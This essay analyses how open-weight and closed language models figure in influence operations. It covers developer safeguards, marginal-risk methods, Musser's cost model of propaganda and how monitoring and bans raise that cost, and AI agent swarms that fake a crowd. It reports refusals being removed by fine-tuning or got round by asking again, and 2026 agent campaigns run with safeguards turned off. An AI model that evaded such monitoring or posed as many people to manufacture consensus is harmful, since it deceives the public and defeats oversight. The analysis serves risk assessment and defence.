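# Open and closed language models as tools of mass persuasion

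## Open models, closed models and influence operations

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to written requests. Developers offer these models to the public in two main ways. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on private machines and modify it. A closed model runs only on servers that its owner controls, and people reach it through an app or a paid programming interface (API). The difference matters for influence operations, which are organised efforts to shift opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind them. The owner of a closed model can refuse a propagandist's requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once the files are on someone else's computer. People disagree about how much this adds to the danger, since propaganda is far older than language models and propagandists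 use closed models too. Central control also carries a risk, because a company that runs a widely used assistant could use it to steer the people who talk to it.

### Weights and post-training

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, sometimes hundreds of billions of them. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) describes two steps in producing them. First, a neural network trains on an immense amount of raw text by guessing the next word, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make later guesses more accurate. The resulting base model is general but awkward to use. The second step, post-training (which the paper calls fine-tuning), continues the training on a small amount of chosen material to change how the model behaves. Post-training can make a model follow instructions, keep to a certain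 style or decline harmful requests.

Fine-tuning a language model costs far less than training one from scratch. By one estimate, training a leading model in 2022 could cost tens of millions of dollars or more, while fine-tuning a public one was probably feasible for any state and for many firms and wealthy individuals. Anyone who downloads a model's weights therefore avoids the cost of the initial training and pays only to adapt the model to their own purposes. One researcher fine-tuned a public model on posts from the message board 4chan, then used it to post more than 30,000 messages there in three days. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals that a developer trained into a model.

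Openness comes in degrees. In 2022 DeepMind kept its Gopher model entirely private, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, Meta gave some outside researchers copies of a model under a licence that banned certain uses, and the BigScience project let anyone download BLOOM. An API can also let customers post-train a model, in which case the owner can see what they are training it to do. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Few prominent models are released with both. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included the data recipe that the formal open-source definition asks for.

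Those omissions matter much less to a propagandist than to a scientist who wants to reproduce a model. The propagandist needs only the weights and enough computing power for self-hosting, which means running a downloaded model on owned or rented computers, where its developer can't monitor its use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore places the critical boundary at the public release of weights.

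### Where a developer can intervene

Developers use several kinds of safeguard against misuse, and open release affects them unequally.

| Point of control | Closed model | Open-weight model after download |
|---|---|---|
| Before release: choosing training data, testing, training the model to refuse | Works, and the owner can redo it | Stays in the weights, but users can often reverse it |
| At each request: filters on questions and answers | Works | Lost on private copies |
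| Watching accounts for patterns of misuse | Works | Lost; only indirect signs remain |
| Banning users | Works until the user opens a new account | Lost |
| Later updates and withdrawal | Reaches every user | Old copies stay in circulation |

Much of the right-hand column comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Even the safeguards that remained did little to stop its testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task but complied when asked again a few times. Refusals of propaganda requests could be easier or harder to overcome.

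Some weaker forms of control remain possible with open models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists watermarks in a model's output, fingerprints that let investigators trace a modified copy to its source, and inference from abuse of comparable closed systems. It notes that watermarks and fingerprints are harder to maintain in open models, and that inference from closed systems does not fully reveal how open models are used. Companies that host open models for paying customers can also apply filters and ban users, though a determined customer can set up a private copy instead. Researchers are working on safeguards built into the weights, but according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), these will resist tampering only to some degree. None of this shows how much harm open release adds beyond what existing models and other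 technologies already allow, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls marginal risk.

The middle column simplifies what happens in practice. A model's owner may vet its customers and still let propagandists in, because marketing firms have ordinary reasons to use a language model and some of them also sell covert political campaigns. Strict vetting also drives away paying users. OpenAI at first asked API customers to state their purposes, then moved to a faster automated sign-up.

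### The stages of an influence operation

Goldstein and colleagues count any covert or deceptive attempt to sway an audience's opinions as an influence operation. The message may be true, and the sender may be a foreign government, a domestic politician or a hired firm. Some operations are meant only to distract people from an unwelcome story, and for those the quality of any single post hardly matters.

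An influence operation has five stages. Operators plan the campaign and choose an audience. They produce content. They distribute it through accounts, websites and other outlets. The content then has to reach real people and, finally, change what they think or do.

Influence operators use language models to produce content and to support the work around it. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts that used ChatGPT to generate social media content, to write code for automating logins and managing interactions across several platforms, and to draft and polish internal work reports. ChatGPT could not supply established accounts or an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) states that operators typically combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different points. One operation can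 therefore use both open and closed models, which complicates any comparison between them.

Language models help mostly indirectly with the fourth stage, reaching people. Platforms and researchers have often caught campaigns because many accounts posted identical text, and a model can word each post differently. A model can also answer strangers in real time, which might make a fake persona more convincing. The operators still need followers, luck or a journalist who is fooled into repeating their claims.

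The last stage, the effect on the audience, is the hardest to observe. In a study cited by Goldstein and colleagues, Christopher Bail and colleagues compared American Twitter users and found that interacting with accounts of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation, had no substantial effect on political attitudes. The agency's influence was clearer in 2016, when it organised a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston, neither of which would have taken place without it. Better writing, tailoring to the reader and long conversations could all increase the effect on opinion, and language models make each of them cheaper to attempt. Experiments are needed to establish whether they work.

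Goldstein and colleagues also ask where defenders could break the chain, and for that purpose they divide it differently, by what a propagandist with a language model needs:

- A capable model has to exist. Developers could try to build models whose output is easier to detect, and governments could restrict training data or specialised chips.
- The propagandist needs access to it. Owners can limit who uses a model and for what, developers can agree on norms for release, and laboratories can guard against theft.
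- The text needs a route to the public. Platforms can demand proof that a human is posting, or work with AI companies to trace suspicious posts.
- The audience has to be open to influence. Media literacy courses and tools that help readers check claims work at this point.

The choice between open and closed release most directly affects access, but it also affects one of the measures for distribution. The owner of a closed model can store what the model writes, and a platform can then check whether a suspicious post matches the stored text. Nobody can run that check on text from a self-hosted model. Proof of personhood and media literacy do not depend on whether a model wrote the text, or on which model did.

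Access limits also face what Goldstein and colleagues call a collective action problem. If one company tightens its rules, propagandists can move to another that has not. If a public model is good enough for the job and as easy to use, restrictions achieve little even if every company tightens its rules. Goldstein and colleagues thought restrictions could still hinder propagandists somewhat as long as closed models remained much more capable than open ones.

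### Outsiders and owners

The manipulators discussed so far are outsiders who use someone else's model to produce messages for other people. The owner of a central service (a chat assistant or social media feed that one company controls and very many people use) could instead slant what the service shows its own users. Goldstein and colleagues describe one way this might happen. Suppose a developer trains a model on text in which every mention of a particular group appears beside false negative news. An ordinary product built on that model, such as a summariser or a customer support bot, may then give slanted answers, and its users would have no sign of it.

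An owner of this kind does not need to create fake accounts or look for readers, because readers come to the service on their own. The safeguards in the table offer little protection here, since the party causing the harm operates them. Self-hosting gives some protection, because nobody can quietly alter a model on the user's own machine. A downloaded model can still carry a slant from its original training, though outsiders are freer to examine and retrain it. A policy that reduces one risk may therefore increase the other.

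### Measuring opinion and spread

Experiments usually report a persuasion effect, which is the difference in average opinion between people who saw a message and a control group who did not, measured in points on a scale from 0 to 100. If people who read an argument for a new tax rate their support at 54 on average, and the control group averages 50, the persuasion effect is 4 points. That could mean that everyone moved by 4 points or that one person in ten moved by 40. The effect also does not account for how many people a message would reach outside the experiment, because the experimenter shows it to everyone in the first group. If an operation with the same effect reached 10,000 people in a city of a million, average opinion in the city would move by 0.04 points.

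Investigators of real operations seldom have a control group, and many of them grade spread instead. Ben Nimmo devised the usual scale in 2020, in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*. It has six categories:

1. The operation stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads to several platforms or to several communities, but not both.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media amplify it.
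5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

The grade does not depend on audience size. Forty fake accounts whose posts draw a million views inside one community on one platform are in Category One, while an operation with 500 views moves to Category Five once a political candidate repeats its story. OpenAI put a cluster of accounts that it called "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One because it found activity on one platform and no sign of breakout.

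The scale suits operations that aim to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it works poorly for operations that build relationships with a few people or settle into a community. The paper quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, making the same point about an influence-for-hire service that the company blocked in 2025. A Category One grade is therefore weak evidence that a slow, conversational operation failed.

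### How far open models trail closed ones

Most estimates of the gap between open and closed models are retrospective. Researchers take an open-weight model, find when a closed model first performed as well, and count the months between.

AISI estimated in July 2026 that open models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also tested models in simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a fictional company that it thought would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these networks as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because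 it rests on fewer tests, and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from either comparison.

Later results do not show the hacking gap closing steadily. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3, the successor model, trails closed models by six to seven months on an index from the research group Epoch AI. A joint assessment by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, performed significantly below the newest closed models in preliminary tests.

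Open-weight models trail closed models by less in general ability. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in 2026 on an index that combines many tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found that, as of 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. It included only publicly available closed models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

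None of these figures measures persuasion, or whether older models were already good enough for influence operations. By Raschka's count, anyone could download a model in December 2026 that matched the leading closed model of early September. Those three months of progress may add very little for producing short posts in bulk, since Goldstein and colleagues thought in 2023 that machines were close to writing convincing tweets. The lag could matter more for long, tailored conversations, if each new model is still better at them than the last.

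## The argument about marginal risk

A propagandist who uses an open-weight model might have done much the same work with a closed model or hired writers. Judging open release therefore means estimating its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of these alternatives. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a method for estimating marginal risk, which a US government review of open models later adopted.

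### Six steps

Kapoor and colleagues borrowed their approach from threat modelling in computer security. For each kind of misuse, an analyst works through six steps:

1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm already occurs without open models.
3. Establish the existing defences, both technical (such as spam filters) and legal.
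4. Look for evidence of added risk. Open models may only duplicate what people can already do, or they may create a new harm or overwhelm a defence that used to work.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against the addition, allowing for new defences and for defenders who use AI themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve or become cheaper to run.

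Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two kinds of misuse and got very different answers. They judged the added risk low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers have long had tools for this and defenders can use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, many such models run on a laptop, and users can easily get round the safeguards.

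Kapoor and colleagues also examined one earlier study of each of seven kinds of misuse: spear-phishing (scam emails tailored to the victim), hacking, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, fake sexual images of adults, and child sexual abuse material. Only the study of child sexual abuse material completed all six steps. They said the other six studies were not necessarily flawed, but could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk.

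For disinformation, Kapoor and colleagues examined a 2023 study by Micah Musser of how much money language models save propagandists. They found that it stated the threat and its assumptions clearly. Musser gave examples of mass posting by Chinese and Russian agencies, but did not analyse its effect on society or how well existing defences worked. The study showed that models make content cheaper to produce, but not whether propagandists needed more content or whether it would influence anyone. It also left out the cost of distribution, such as maintaining fake profiles and avoiding moderators. Kapoor and colleagues thought this cost probably exceeded the cost of writing, but did not estimate it.

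### A worked case: 10,000 fake news articles a month

Suppose a state agency wants 10,000 fake articles a month for a network of websites that pose as small-town newspapers. It has a budget, engineers and some fluent speakers of the target language. It wants readers to distrust their local election officials, so it hides a few hostile stories among many harmless ones. These details are enough to complete the first step.

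The existing risk is harder to state. Without AI, the agency could hire about a hundred people to write five articles a day each, or it could copy real local news and alter it. A government can afford either. The second step lacks evidence about how many people visit such sites and whether the visits change what they think.

Several defences already exist. The owner of a closed model can refuse the work or ban the agency's accounts. Hosting companies can take the sites down, search engines and social media platforms can stop showing them, and journalists can expose them. Only the model owner's defences depend on which model the agency uses. It is also unclear how often each defence succeeds.

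The fourth step has at least three possible answers, because it depends on what the agency would have used instead.

| The agency's alternative | What an open-weight model adds | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hired writers | A large saving in labour | Whether a shortage of writers was holding the agency back |
| A closed model | No refusals or bans, and no records in the owner's hands | How often owners catch requests that look like ordinary journalism |
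| An older open-weight model | Perhaps better prose | Whether readers would notice |

The second row may favour open models less than it first appears. A request for 400 words on a school board meeting looks innocent, so a closed model's owner could detect misuse only from the pattern of requests. Kapoor and colleagues point out the same difficulty in hacking, where legitimate and malicious users ask for similar things.

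Possible new defences include search engines giving less prominence to unknown news sites and local papers adopting a shared way of proving who they are. Neither requires knowing which model wrote an article, but both would need testing. The main assumption to declare in the sixth step is that the agency is limited by how many articles it can write. If the limit is instead the number of readers, 10,000 articles may achieve little more than 1,000.

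### Reasons to expect a small addition

Sceptics about AI and misinformation have argued much of this case, although they write about generative AI in general and say little about open models. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories are already plentiful and free, and most of them go unnoticed. A small group of very active users consumes most of the misinformation online, and these users differ from others in their strong partisanship or low trust in institutions, not in having better access to it. Attention is also finite, so extra articles compete for the same hours.

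They are equally doubtful that better writing would matter. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see the improved fakes. AI can also help honest journalists. Because people see far more reliable than misleading material, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to give misinformation the advantage.

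This argument works best for people who go looking for conspiracy theories. A fake local newspaper exploits the common and often unmet demand for local news, so its readers need no appetite for falsehood. Simon, Altay and Mercier also acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media. In 2023 they set aside as entirely speculative the possibility that chatbots might befriend people in large numbers and then feed them misinformation. That possibility is harder to set aside now that models can sustain long conversations.

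Given the worked case, the sceptics' better argument is about distribution. Generative AI does not by itself improve the channels that carry messages to people, and even campaigns with excellent channels persuade few voters. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. They also cite an eight-month social media campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters, which produced only small differences in turnout. These campaigns were lawful and could buy advertising openly, whereas a covert operation has to find its audience without being caught.

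More recent experiments have led the sceptics to concede part of the argument. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Simon accepts that models can change people's minds in paid studies, but thinks getting their attention is much harder. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once the cost of reaching people is included, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional campaigning. A saving of about a quarter to a half is useful, but modest given that language models make writing the messages almost free.

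Two recent cases complicate the claim about distribution. One is Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that plants invented stories and has social media influencers spread them. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University tracked 11 of its stories about the supposed extravagance of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and discussed them in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). Each story contained a word that people had rarely or never used alongside his name, such as "Cartier", so the researchers could measure the story's spread by counting that word. In the week after its release, a story made up an average of about 8% of all discussion of Zelenskyy on X. Linvill argues that an operation can succeed by changing what people talk about, even if nobody changes their mind, because politicians may mistake the talk for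 public opinion.

The finding makes it harder to conclude that an operation had no effect just because no effect on opinion was measured. It is much weaker evidence that open models are dangerous. A keyword count includes people who mention a story to mock it, and Storm-1516 got its results with 11 stories and a supply of influencers. An open-weight model could have written those stories, but one person could also have written them in a week or two.

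In the other case, AI systems distributed the false claims. In October 2026 a fake video, probably AI-generated and linked to Russia, accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims. An operator who can get a story into a chatbot's answers no longer has to attract readers to an obscure website. Publishing many articles may help here in a way that it does not with human readers, because a chatbot may draw on pages that almost nobody visits. The agency in the worked case could therefore have a reason to want all 10,000 articles.

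Propagandists also use closed models, which is another reason to expect open models to add little risk. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, reports that Iranian state propagandists used Claude, Anthropic's closed model, to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and that a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova used it to write articles. Closed access did not keep these propagandists out, but it did let Anthropic see what they were doing. DiResta's source for the Iranian case is Anthropic's own threat report, which would not exist if the propagandists had used a self-hosted model.

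### Reasons to expect a large one

The release of an open model can't be undone, even if the model later turns out to be unusually good at propaganda. Earlier releases can't be undone either, so a new one adds a lasting risk only to the extent that it is more useful to propagandists than the models they already have.

Developers cannot monitor self-hosted models, but this matters less than it might because propaganda has to appear in public to have any effect, and platforms can still look for it there. Defenders do lose the chance to catch an operation while it is still preparing, and they lose access to the operators' instructions to the model, which can reveal what the operators wanted.

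Small groups may gain the most. The state agency could have hired a hundred writers, but three activists or a small marketing firm could not. For them, a free model that never refuses could make an impossible project feasible. Kapoor and colleagues caution that using open models still takes some expertise and computing power, and a beginner may find a closed model's app easier. Small groups are also the least likely to have influencers or established accounts, so they could produce as much text as a state and still have hardly any readers.

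The most ambitious argument for a large risk is that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could solve the distribution problem themselves. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five traits. They keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

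A swarm of agents would persuade by imitating a crowd. People judge a claim partly by how many others seem to believe it, which is reasonable if those others made up their minds independently. But if one operator runs fifty accounts that report the same problem in different communities, their reports are at most one piece of evidence, and a reader has no easy way to tell them from the reports of fifty independent strangers. Schroeder and colleagues call this appearance of agreement synthetic consensus. The agents could also map social networks to find receptive communities, win followers there over months, and test many versions of a message to see which spreads.

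For comparison, Schroeder and colleagues cite the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They think the campaign illustrates the limits of manual operations in cost, speed and how often operators can try something new, and that AI could lift those limits. They do not attribute the campaign's results to technical shortcomings alone.

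Much of this is projection, as Schroeder and colleagues say. They describe the harms as conditional on how platforms rank content, what earns money and how the public responds, and they note that people may turn back to accountable news outlets. There is now some evidence that operators are trying. Writing for *The New York Times*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that Iran, China and groups in Israel had set hundreds of agents to work on social media, using Chinese open-weight models. The agents opened fake accounts and posted with minimal human involvement, and in most cases the operators had turned off the models' safeguards. The campaigns were crude. The reporting establishes that people use open models in this way, but not whether the campaigns changed anyone's opinion.

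A swarm of thousands of accounts that push the same claims may leave statistical traces, even if every post is worded differently. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to search for these traces continuously. They expect attackers to adapt, so they aim to make swarms expensive rather than to stop every one.

Schroeder and colleagues say little about open models except that open releases make access easier, but the distinction between open and closed models probably matters more for swarms than for fake newspapers. A swarm of a thousand personas needs a constant stream of text in a thousand voices, all reacting to live political arguments. The owner of a closed model has a fair chance of noticing that stream unless the operator spreads the work over many accounts, but no model owner sees the requests when the operator hosts an open model itself.

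### Compared with what?

In the worked case, the added risk depended on which of the three alternatives was used for comparison. Developers also have to choose a comparison when they decide whether to release a model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. The paper reviews the developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they refer to.

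Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company released its Inkling models after concluding that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. This is a sensible test for a single release, since withholding a model that offers propagandists nothing new protects nobody. But small increases in risk can add up over many releases. If each of ten releases makes an operation 5% cheaper than the one before, every step looks minor, yet the operation ends up 40% cheaper. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares this to boiling a frog, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope to judge open releases only against earlier open releases. The post *marginal risk is bs*, which is about human extinction rather than propaganda, adds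 that a developer can pass any such test by taking smaller steps.

Marginal risk involves two separate questions. The first is whether a particular new model makes propaganda easier than existing open models do. For bulk news articles, the difference is probably small, since older models already write acceptable ones. The second is whether open models as a group have made propaganda easier than it would be if only closed models existed. They may have, even if each new model added little.

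The increase should also be stated in absolute terms, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends. Doubling the audience of an operation with 500 readers adds 500 people, while a 5% increase for one that reaches 10 million adds 500,000.

### When nobody can see the use

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk for many kinds of misuse, including disinformation. This gap in the evidence justifies believing that the risk is low only if evidence of a high risk would probably have been found.

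An observer might start out thinking it equally likely that open models have or have not added a serious risk. If serious misuse would come to light 90% of the time, and there are no false alarms, finding nothing should lower the estimate of that risk from 50% to about 9%. If misuse would come to light only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 44%. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two results is why self-hosting matters to the argument.

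Self-hosting conceals which model wrote a text much better than it conceals the text. An operation that shifted national opinion would have to reach a great many people, and somebody would probably notice it, even if nobody could trace it to an open model. Evidence about total harm is therefore useful for judging which of the two views is closer to the truth. Simon and Altay looked back at the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects many people had predicted from AI did not occur. If AI of every kind had little effect that year, open models can't have had a large one. But their conclusion predates the agent campaigns of 2026, and it does not rule out harm in a single town or a small online community.

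Some of the evidence is missing because few developers have looked for it. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed evaluation practices suited to the risks of open-weight models and checked 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026 against them. Only one family met all of the criteria, and most met none. Existing tests may not cover persuasion. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace (2026) judged from tests in biology and hacking that OpenAI's open gpt-oss models would do limited new harm.

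Even better testing would not settle how much these campaigns influence people. *From Panic to Policy* (2024) describes research on foreign propaganda as limited in scope and methodologically difficult, with influence hard to trace even where researchers collect data systematically. In October 2026, DiResta held that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that questions remain about whether they influence public opinion. The same uncertainty applies to operations that use closed models, which makes any confident estimate of the marginal risk of open models, high or low, hard to defend.

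The six steps do not settle who should bear the burden of proof in deciding whether to release a model. A developer can publish a withheld model later but can't take back a published one, which is a reason for caution when the evidence is limited. Kapoor and colleagues would object that withholding a model also has drawbacks. They say their method is an incomplete guide to release because it does not weigh the benefits of openness, including more widely shared control over what models may say, and cannot account for dangers that nobody has foreseen.

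## Cost models of propaganda production

Language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but the saving depends on how much human work remains. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates this saving for short social media posts. It compares three methods: employees write every post, check drafts from a closed model, or check drafts from an open-weight model that the operator hosts.

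### The break-even point

The calculation uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| w | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 |
| L | Posts a person writes in an hour | 5 to 25 |
| α | How many times faster a person checks a draft than writes a post | 2 to 10 |
| IC | Inference cost, the cost of generating one draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 |
| p | Share of drafts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit | Varied from 0 to 1 |
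| λ | Chance that a closed model's owner detects misuse, per draft | Varied |
| P | Cost of getting round a ban | Half an hour's to two hours' wages |
| FC | Fixed cost of obtaining or adapting a model | Depends on the scenario |

Musser took the wages and writing speeds from job adverts and press reports about two Russian propaganda employers, the Internet Research Agency and Cyber Front Z. The values of α come from studies of programmers who use AI to complete code, a task that is only a rough stand-in for writing propaganda.

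A handwritten post costs w/L. When a model writes the drafts, each draft costs w/(αL) to check and IC to generate. Only a share p of them is usable, so the operator needs 1/p drafts on average for every post. A usable post therefore costs:

(w/(αL) + IC) / p

The break-even point is easier to see with simpler letters. Let h be the wage cost of a handwritten post (w/L), let a be the speed advantage of checking (α), and let c be the cost of generating a draft (IC). Using the model saves money when (h/a + c)/p is less than h. Multiplying both sides by p and dividing by h gives:

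p > 1/a + c/h

Suppose a worker earns $6 an hour and writes 15 posts in that time, so h is 40 cents. The worker can check a draft in a fifth of the time it takes to write a post, so checking costs 8 cents, and generating each draft costs 1 cent. The threshold is then 1/5 + 1/40, or 22.5%. If 75% of the drafts are usable, a post costs (8 + 1)/0.75 = 12 cents, which is 70% less than writing it by hand. If only 20% are usable, a post costs 45 cents, and the operator would save money by having the worker write posts without the model.

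Because the true values are uncertain, Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from the ranges in the table. The average threshold was 25%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%, and most of that spread came from uncertainty about α. A model that produced usable drafts 75% of the time cut the cost of a post by about 67% on average. The paper's abstract gives a maximum saving of up to 70% for a highly reliable model, although the same formula and ranges yield about 75% if every draft is usable. Even with a perfect model, the saving is limited because someone still has to read each draft.

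Over a campaign of 10 million posts, the 67% saving comes to about $3 million, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Few operators work on that scale. Musser estimated from files that Twitter released for 2018 to 2021 that networks linked to Serbia and Saudi Arabia each produced about 17 million posts, and Russia 5 million. The files were incomplete, so the real totals were probably higher. Even so, $3 million spread over several years is a small sum for a government.

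### What monitoring adds to the cost

The owner of a closed model can raise the cost by detecting misuse and banning accounts. A banned operator can usually open another account, so Musser treats each ban as a delay that costs P in wages. The expected cost of a usable post becomes:

(w/(αL) + IC + λP) / p

In the example above, getting around a ban might take an hour and a quarter and so cost $7.50. If the owner detects one draft in 1,000, the cost of a post rises from 12 to 13 cents. At one in 100, it rises to 22 cents. At about one in 36, it reaches 40 cents, and the model no longer saves money. Across the full ranges, Musser found that an owner would need to detect about 4% of drafts to deter a propagandist completely, again assuming that 75% are usable. The paper's estimates run from 0.9% to 12%.

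Now suppose the propagandist can also download an open-weight model whose drafts are usable 70% of the time. Ignoring set-up costs, a post from that model costs 9/0.70, or 12.9 cents. The propagandist will switch to it once bans push the closed model's cost per post above 12.9 cents, which takes only one detection in about 1,200 drafts. Monitoring can therefore add less than 1 cent to the cost of each post, compared with up to 28 cents when there was no open model. Over 10 million posts, the most it can add falls from $2.8 million to about $86,000.

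Musser reaches the same conclusion with the full ranges. If both models produce usable drafts more than half the time and the open one is 90% as reliable as the closed one, the best possible monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of 10 million posts. The paper also gives $740,000 for models whose drafts are usable 75% and 70% of the time, but that looks too high, since its own formula gives about $100,000.

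The penalty P covers only a worker's time. A model's owner might also tell social media platforms which accounts posted the text, and the operator could then lose those accounts too. A harsher penalty would give the operator a reason to switch to the open model sooner, but it would not raise the maximum that monitoring can add to the cost of a long campaign. That maximum depends on how much worse the open model is.

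Real propagandists may not switch as readily as the formula implies. Convincing fake video, for example, existed for years before it became common in influence operations. Musser suggests that propagandists may settle for what is convenient. He also speculates that a bureaucracy that rewards departments for having more staff would have little reason to save labour, though it is unclear whether any major propaganda outlet works that way. Small campaigns may also prefer a closed model despite the monitoring, because it saves them the work of setting up their own. In one of Musser's scenarios, an operator can spend $600 adapting an open model to be as reliable as a closed one whose owner detects one draft in 1,000. The open model becomes cheaper only after about 130,000 posts.

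### Why states gain little from training their own model

A government could train a private model from scratch and avoid both monitoring and reliance on other people's releases. Musser imagines one that costs $4.6 million, an estimate of GPT-3's training cost, and never produces an unusable draft. The alternative is the open model, which is adapted for $600 and produces usable drafts 85% of the time.

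The expensive model's only advantage here is that workers discard fewer drafts. In the running example, that lowers the cost of a post from 10.6 to 9 cents, so the government would need about 290 million posts to recover its money. Musser's average is 410 million posts, with an interval from 82 million to 1.1 billion. By one estimate cited in the paper, the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million comments a year, but many separate officials write them, so no single office would recover the cost. A better open model might also appear before the government recovered the cost of the private one.

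The result changes if the private model needs no human checker. Compared with paying people to write the posts, at Musser's average of 44 cents each, it would then pay for itself after 10.7 million posts. But if an open model can also work unsupervised, the government again has little reason to train its own.

### The same calculation at 2026 prices

Musser based the inference cost on the output price alone, assuming 40 tokens a post (a token is a word or part of a word). That leaves out the instructions and conversation a model reads, and any reasoning it does before it answers. A more realistic draft in 2026 might use 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. The table applies the prices in Anthropic's *Pricing*, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* to such a draft. It keeps the example's assumptions that a handwritten post costs 40 cents and that a person can check a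 draft five times as fast as they can write a post.

| Model | Access | Cost per draft | Usable share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Closed | 0.035 cents | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, off-peak | Open-weight | 0.17 cents | 20.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 1.4 cents | 23.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 3.5 cents | 28.8% |

The DeepSeek figure is what the company charges to run the model on its own servers, so it only approximates the cost of self-hosting. With that price and Musser's full ranges for wages and speeds, the average threshold falls from 25% to about 21%. If drafts were free, it would fall only to 20%, because the cost of checking them would stay the same.

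Prices also do not always fall. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, not much less than the $60 Musser used for GPT-4. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model, Flash, cost $0.28 per million output tokens when the software developer Simon Willison compared prices in April 2026, and at least $0.66 by September. The cheapest model in the table is closed, so the reason to use an open model in 2026 is more to avoid refusals and bans than to save money.

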